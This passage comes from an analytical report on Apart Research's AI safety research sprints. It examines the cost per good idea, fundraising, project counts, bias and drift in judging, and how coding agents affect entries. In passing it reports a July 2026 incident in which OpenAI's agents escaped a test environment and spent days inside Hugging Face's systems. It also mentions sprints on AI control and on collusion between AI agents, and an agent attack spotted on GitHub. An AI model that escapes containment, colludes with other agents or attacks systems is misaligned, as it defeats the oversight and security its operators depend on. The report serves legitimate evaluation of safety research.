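Nine of the 18 ideas that reach the Fellowship are good, so each good idea costs about $53,000. Sending all 200 teams straight to the Fellowship would find all 20 good ideas but cost $3 million, or $150,000 per good idea.

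Screening costs much less for each good idea it finds, but it misses 11 others. Finding those too would cost another $2,523,500, or about $229,000 each. A funder who thinks a good safety idea is worth more than that would do better to skip screening, if Apart had the staff to support 200 teams at once.

The saving also depends on pass rates that nobody has measured. If the judges and the Studio couldn't tell good ideas from poor ones, and 18 teams still reached the Fellowship, on average 1.8 of their ideas would be good, at about $265,000 each. Skipping both stages and giving Fellowship places to teams at random would then be cheaper, at $150,000 per good idea.

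Apart's prices leave out the computing that its partners donate, which is worth $400 for each sprint team, over $1,000 for each Studio participant and over $5,000 for each fellow. In the example, the donated computing is worth at least $494,000, more than the total cash cost. Local groups have costs too. AI Safety Colombia calculated that adding a site in Bogotá to a 2026 sprint cost about $310 per finished report, most of which Apart paid. That is close to the $312.50 per report for the five sprints in the example.

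Participants contribute the most. If 600 people each work 20 hours over a weekend, their 12,000 hours are worth $600,000 at $50 an hour, which is more than the $476,500 in cash. Apart also asks fellows to work at least 10 hours a week for at least 12 weeks, by default without a stipend. The 54 fellows in the example would work at least 6,480 hours, worth another $324,000.

Screening still saves volunteers' time overall, because 600 fellows would work at least 72,000 hours. But the burden falls mainly on people who get no further support. In the example, 152 teams work a total of 9,120 hours and stop after the weekend, including eight teams that had a good idea. Many participants will have learned something or enjoyed themselves, which may be all they wanted. The weekend is a cheap test for Apart and its donors because the participants are unpaid.

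### The 2025 fundraiser

Apart Research nearly ran out of money in spring 2025. It said its funding would end in June and asked the public for $954,800, enough to pay eight full-time staff and run its programmes for a year. It had raised about $680,000 over the previous 12 months.

In *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*, a past participant who had given about $300 the previous December asked what had gone wrong. By then the campaign had raised $346 on Manifund, where it needed $10,000 to receive any money, though Apart was also collecting donations on its own website. Apart survived, but by November it had about four full-time staff, half the number in its funding request.

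The shortfall is weak evidence of the quality of the sprints. In its reply, Apart Research said that the Long-Term Future Fund, one of its main funders, had rejected its application because the fund was short of money, even though the reviewer had rated the application second highest. Open Philanthropy had given less than Apart hoped. Apart also admitted that it had expanded on the assumption that its income would keep rising as it had since 2022.

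The campaign shows what evidence donors had. Apart told them that $100,000 would enable four peer-reviewed papers, or $25,000 each. But dividing its $954,800 budget by its target of 10 to 15 new papers gives between $64,000 and $95,000 each. The $25,000 figure leaves out much of the cost of running the organisation, while the higher estimate includes the cost of everything else Apart does. Neither measures the cost of producing a good idea, and a donor who saw only the $25,000 figure could easily expect too much from a donation.

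Apart also wrote that it had been surprised by "how important anecdotes actually are" to funders, and it filled the campaign with personal stories. In November it quoted a former fellow, Luke Marks, who credited the Fellowship with 1.5 to 2 years of career progress he would not otherwise have made. His figure is a guess, like the fellows' testimony in Apart's earlier application. Placements are firmer evidence that participants' careers advanced, but they don't show whether the research was useful. Tice later founded a research organisation and another member of the noise-injection team got a job at Anthropic, and both would count as successes for Apart even if noise injection turned out to be useless.

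Papers and research grants come closer to measuring ideas, because reviewers outside Apart have to approve them. Apart says it helped one team win a £60,000 grant from the UK AI Security Institute. But both leave out the ideas Apart turned away, so a funder cannot use them to tell how many good ones it missed. One way to find out would be to give Studio places to ten rejected teams chosen at random and see how they did, which would cost only about $30,000 at Apart's prices.

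This gap matters more if new ideas are getting harder to find. Apart Research listed "diminishing returns on novelty" for its hackathons among the risks for donors, and said it would respond by working closely with AI labs and moving quickly to neglected topics. If the share of good ideas in the example fell from 10% to 5% while the pass rates stayed the same, the cost of each good idea would rise from about $53,000 to about $90,000. Apart could still report as many sprints, participants and projects as before, and a funder who relied on those totals would not notice the change.

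## 2026: hundreds of entries in a weekend and the problem of judging them

Up to November 2025, Apart's sprints averaged about 11 reports each. One sprint in September 2026 drew 234 entries, more than the first 19 sprints combined.

### What the new totals count

By November 2025, Apart Research had counted 485 reports, over 5,000 participants and 45 sprints. Eleven months later, it counted more than 1,700 projects, 8,700 participants and 50 sprints. The number of projects had more than tripled, while the number of sprints had grown only slightly.

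Rounding explains part of this. Gigascale Laboratories and Apart Research's *AI Control Hackathon*, which announced a Sydney event in March 2026, already counted "55+" sprints, so the October figure is only a minimum. Apart may also have changed what it counts as a sprint, since going from 45 to 55 by March would have meant ten sprints in about four months.

The growth in projects is mostly real, because totals for individual sprints account for much of it. The January figures below come from Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues, and the March figures come from AI Safety Tracker's *AI Control Hackathon 2026* (2026). The June figure comes from a local organiser, and the September figures come from a judge.

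| Sprint in 2026 | People | Projects | People per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI manipulation, January | 500+ | 70 | 7 |
| AI control, March | 700+ | 126 | 6 |
| Global South, June | – | 216 | – |
| Incident response, September | 971 signups | 234 | 4 |

These four sprints produced 646 of the roughly 1,215 new projects. Apart expected over 100 teams at its biosecurity sprint in April. Another sprint, with over 1,000 participants, was still under way when Apart published the figure of 485. That sprint would have added 140 to 250 projects, at four to seven people per project. The remaining 220 to 330 or so came either from other sprints or from a change in how projects were counted.

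Apart's figure for published work went from 22 "peer-reviewed publications" to more than 60 "publications". The second term can also cover preprints and other work that hasn't passed peer review, so the figures don't show that peer-reviewed output tripled.

### One judge and eight reports

Apart ran the September sprint with CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. It focused on a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and spent days inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The organisers wanted teams to turn the public evidence into response methods that defenders and regulators could use, according to allai.events' *AI Incident Response Sprint* (2026).

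Schipper (2026), one of the judges, wrote in *Eight reports, one bar* that Apart gave him eight reports to score and estimated 20 to 30 minutes for each, including written feedback. At that rate, judging all 234 entries once would take 78 to 117 hours and require about 30 judges with eight reports each.

Judges give each project three scores from 1 to 5, for impact and innovation, quality of execution, and clarity of presentation. In its public rubric, Apart defines a 3 as "solid hackathon work" and expects at most 5 to 10% of projects to earn a 5 on any one criterion, so judges can check whether they are giving too many 5s.

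Schipper took more precautions than Apart required. He applied the same questions to every report, such as whether an outsider could check the main claim, and let each question affect only one score, so that a good layout could not raise the score for execution. He also wrote a sentence explaining each report's score. Before submitting, he ran a short script that compared the first four reports with the last four. He did not let it change any scores, because he thought a tool with that power would end up doing the judging.

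The average for presentation had risen from 2.50 to 3.25. Schipper concluded that his standard had slipped by that much over one long evening and the next day. He reread the first four reports and decided he had been too harsh on two of them.

The scores alone are weak evidence of this. His eight presentation scores were 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4. There are 70 ways to choose which four come first, and in 18 of them the last four average at least 0.75 more than the first four. A rise this large would happen by chance about one time in four, even if his standard never changed. The later reports may also have been better. His averages for impact and execution rose too, by 0.50 and 0.25, which fits either explanation. The rereading is better evidence, although by then he knew the direction of the script's result.

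Apart could find out how common drift is by asking all its judges what order they read their reports in. If it assigned the reports at random, the second halves of 30 piles should be no better on average than the first halves, so consistently higher scores in the second halves would mean that judges were getting more lenient.

Schipper also wrote that two of his eight reports "stood up properly", which he considered normal for a weekend. If the eight were a random sample, that result is compatible with anywhere from about 3% to 65% of all entries meeting his standard. Another judge might have picked a different two. His account is most useful as a description of how a careful judge works, and it provides little evidence about the other 226 entries.

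### Why winners tend to be overrated

Even judges who are right on average will overrate the winners. Suppose a sprint receives 200 reports, of which 180 deserve a 3 and 20 deserve a 4. Each report gets one overall score, which is right half the time, one point too high a quarter of the time, and one point too low the rest of the time.

| Deserved score | Reports | Given 2 | Given 3 | Given 4 | Given 5 |
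|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 180 | 45 | 90 | 45 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The five reports that scored a 5 win the prizes. All five are good, but each deserves a 4, and a fresh judge would give them a 4 on average. The judges' errors cancel out over the 200 reports but not among the winners, because no report could reach a 5 without an error in its favour.

The next group, the 55 reports that scored 4, is worse because 45 of them deserve a 3. A funder who followed up every report that scored 4 or more would get 60 projects, only a quarter of them good. The funder would also miss five good reports that scored 3, the same score as 90 ordinary ones.

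A second judge helps most with the highest-scoring reports. Rereading only the top 60 would take another 20 to 30 hours. If the second judge were as accurate as the first and made independent errors, about 22 of the 60 would get at least a 4 again, and half of those would be good. The second reading would help less if both judges rewarded fluent writing.

Some prizes also depend on more than the scores. The organisers split the six winning places in the June sprint by region, with three for Latin America, two for Asia-Pacific and one for Africa. For a November sprint, Apart Research's *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* (2026) promised teams in Los Angeles an extra local contest with short presentations and a live audience vote. People who have heard only a short talk can judge how well it was presented much better than they can judge the research behind it.

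### What a result tells a beginner

A prize means that a few readers thought a team's report did well against the others that weekend. It doesn't establish that the finding is true or that the idea deserves six more months of work. An experienced researcher will probably know this, but a newcomer with nothing to compare the prize to may not.

Teams can also misread a low score. In the example, 45 of the 200 teams get a 2 for work that deserves a 3, and they could wrongly conclude that they are bad at research. A low score may also reflect an easily fixed omission. Under Apart's rubric, a report needs to acknowledge its limitations to earn a 3 for execution, so a team could miss a 3 by leaving out a paragraph.

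Apart aims to send feedback to every team, but Schipper notes that it cannot when the assigned judge doesn't file a review. A missing review doesn't reflect the quality of the work, but a team that hears nothing may take it as a rejection unless Apart explains what happened.

Written feedback is the best protection against these mistakes. A team can act on a comment such as "The central claim can't be checked without your data", but not on a score of 2 alone. Apart sends teams the critique without the judge's name, which probably makes judges franker, but means the team can't tell whether a specialist wrote it. The time limit also restricts the feedback, since half an hour is enough to spot an unsupported claim but rarely enough to rerun an experiment.

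Many participants gain something whatever their score. The fullest account of this comes from the Bogotá site of the June sprint. In *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, the main organiser reports that 33 people came on the Friday and 25 submitted a report, most of whom had never done AI safety research. Nine of the 13 who answered a survey beforehand had at most read about the field or taken a course.

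Sixteen of the 33 people answered Apart's survey afterwards. All 16 were satisfied, 14 were trying to move into AI safety work, and nine were continuing their project or starting related work. The organiser advised taking the career figure "with a pinch of salt". If none of the 17 who didn't answer were trying to enter the field, the share would be 42% rather than 88%. The figure also counts everyone trying to change career, whether or not they succeed.

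The hub was also selective, with 179 applicants for about 40 places and priority for people who had already engaged with AI safety. Six of its 11 projects ranked in the top 20% of the 216 entries, compared with about two expected by chance. AI Safety México ran hubs for an entry-level audience in the same sprint, and only one of its 19 projects ranked that high, compared with about four expected by chance. The scores seem to reflect real differences between teams, but these may have been differences in preparation or mentoring as much as in the ideas.

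The Bogotá organiser believes that one application question, which asked what problem the applicant wanted to work on and how they would start, predicted the quality of the reports better than credentials did. If so, organisers might be able to do some of the weekend's sorting beforehand, with almost no effort, by reading a few sentences from each applicant. But the organiser published no comparison, and nobody could see what the rejected applicants would have produced.

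### What coding agents change

AI coding agents make it much easier to finish a prototype in a weekend. In the table of 2026 sprints, the number of people per project fell from about seven in January to about four in September, which is consistent with this. The fall could also be due to smaller teams, or to some sprints counting signups and others counting participants.

The best experiment on the question so far is small. In 2025 METR, the evaluation group that had earlier worked with Apart, helped run a one-day hackathon in San Francisco that randomly assigned teams to work with or without AI. According to the event page, *Man vs. Machine*, the teams had eight hours, and METR planned to analyse their submissions and scores.

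The result was close. Of the 37 teams that took part, three from each side reached the final, according to The Decoder's *"Man vs. Machine" hackathon split teams into human and AI-assisted*. An AI-assisted team won with a tool for reviewing code. WIRED's *Inside the Man vs. Machine Hackathon* (2025) describes a METR researcher's live scoreboard, which showed no clear leader half an hour into the judging.

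With 18 or 19 teams on each side, only a large advantage would have stood out. According to Briefly's excerpt from the WIRED article, an organiser said that several people left after being assigned to a team without AI. These departures somewhat weakened the random assignment. If the people who left were those who relied on AI most, the remaining teams without AI were stronger than random assignment would have made them, and the contest understated the benefit of AI. METR does not appear to have published its analysis, and coding agents have improved greatly since then.

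The contest also differed from a research sprint because its judges assessed creativity, usefulness, technical impressiveness and execution, and didn't have to decide whether a finding was true. Agents can help a team run 20 experiments instead of two, but someone still has to notice if a comparison was unfair or if the report included only the best run. Running more experiments leaves the team less time to think about each one, and the judge still has half an hour to check the work.

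Agents also make it harder to tell who did the work. OpenAI ran the Parameter Golf contest partly to find talented researchers. According to Tokenfeed's *Parameter Golf*, agents drew in more entrants, produced more submissions and suggested some of the techniques. OpenAI acknowledged that this complicated attribution. Apart has the same problem when it uses sprints to find people, but it matters much less when Apart wants good ideas, since a sound result is useful whoever thought of it.

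Apart could at least ask teams how they used AI. Its entry form for the December 2026 sprint requires a PDF and has room for code, slides and a recording, but it has no field for this. Apart may cover it in its report template or prize terms instead. If teams briefly stated which parts an agent wrote and what they checked by hand, a judge would know where to look for mistakes.

### Would a week be better?

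One response to shallow work is to allow more time. In an online discussion, someone proposed replacing the taught course at ARENA, which trains people for technical AI safety work, with four research sprints of about a week each. They argued that most people ARENA accepts could already do solid research and would gain more from doing it than from exercises.

Someone from ARENA replied that week-long sprints seemed useful and the field had too few of them, but that beginners would need close mentoring, probably more than a course requires. They expected sprints to work better for people who already knew ARENA's material, but thought few people get through it alone. The proposer answered that the plan was for people midway through their training, so the two disagreed less about beginners than it first seemed.

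The June sprint supports the point about mentoring. On the first day in Mexico, many participants expected to build a product, and mentors had to steer them towards a research question. In Bogotá, the strongest technical mentors were available only online, and technical teams said they needed more help in person. Without mentors, a beginner given a week instead of a weekend might just spend longer on the wrong question.

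Apart Research also helps teams by preparing more of the project in advance. For its October 2026 sprint on collusion between AI agents, it gave each research question a suggested weekend project, a rough cost estimate and a version that runs on an ordinary laptop. This should prevent many failures unrelated to the idea being tested. But a team that follows the suggestion is testing the organisers' idea rather than its own.

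The proposer also suspected that people who went from a shorter version of the course to elite fellowships would have got in anyway. ARENA's representative said in the discussion that attending had made a difference for borderline applicants in an unpublished analysis, but that this might be because of ARENA's name on their CVs. A sprint prize could likewise help someone's career even if the judges were wrong about the project.

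### The path on offer in December 2026

The next sprint, from 11 to 13 December, is about distinguishing AI agents that act on their own from those that a person is steering. Apart Research's *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026) gives the example of a GitHub contributor who caught an agent's attack and assumed that a malicious person was closely directing it, when a government body was loosely supervising it.

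Teams can collect examples of real agent activity, simulate agents, or build a method for telling the types apart. One suggestion is to look at timing, because an autonomous agent may act on a schedule, while a steered one tends to act after a message and a delay typical of a human. Simulations suit a weekend well because the team knows who is steering each agent and can check a method's answers, although a method that works on simulated agents may fail on real ones. The judges will also favour work built for next year's agents, but no experiment this December can show whether a project meets that criterion.

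The cash prizes total at least $8,000, twice the main prize fund in November. Anyone who refers a winner gets the same amount as the winner. The scheme should attract more entrants, but it does not give judges more time for each report.

Selected teams continue to the Fellowship, and the top teams may also get interviews with Apart or its partner Abarian, an AI security lab. Apart doesn't mention its middle stage, the Studio, in this announcement, the November one or its current list of programmes. A page from earlier in 2026 still described the Studio, so Apart may have ended it, merged it into the Fellowship or just left it out.

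If the Studio has gone, the judges' mistakes matter more. In the invented cost example earlier, nine of the 18 ideas that reached the Fellowship were good. If Apart filled those places at random from the 48 ideas that passed the weekend, only 4.5 would be good on average. The cost of each good idea would rise from about $53,000 to $74,000, even after the saving from not running the Studio.

Between late October and early December, Apart also added a programme called Grand Challenges to its website, described as "Research programs on hard open problems in AI safety." It could suit ideas too large to test in a weekend, but so far Apart has directed teams only to the Fellowship in its sprint announcements.
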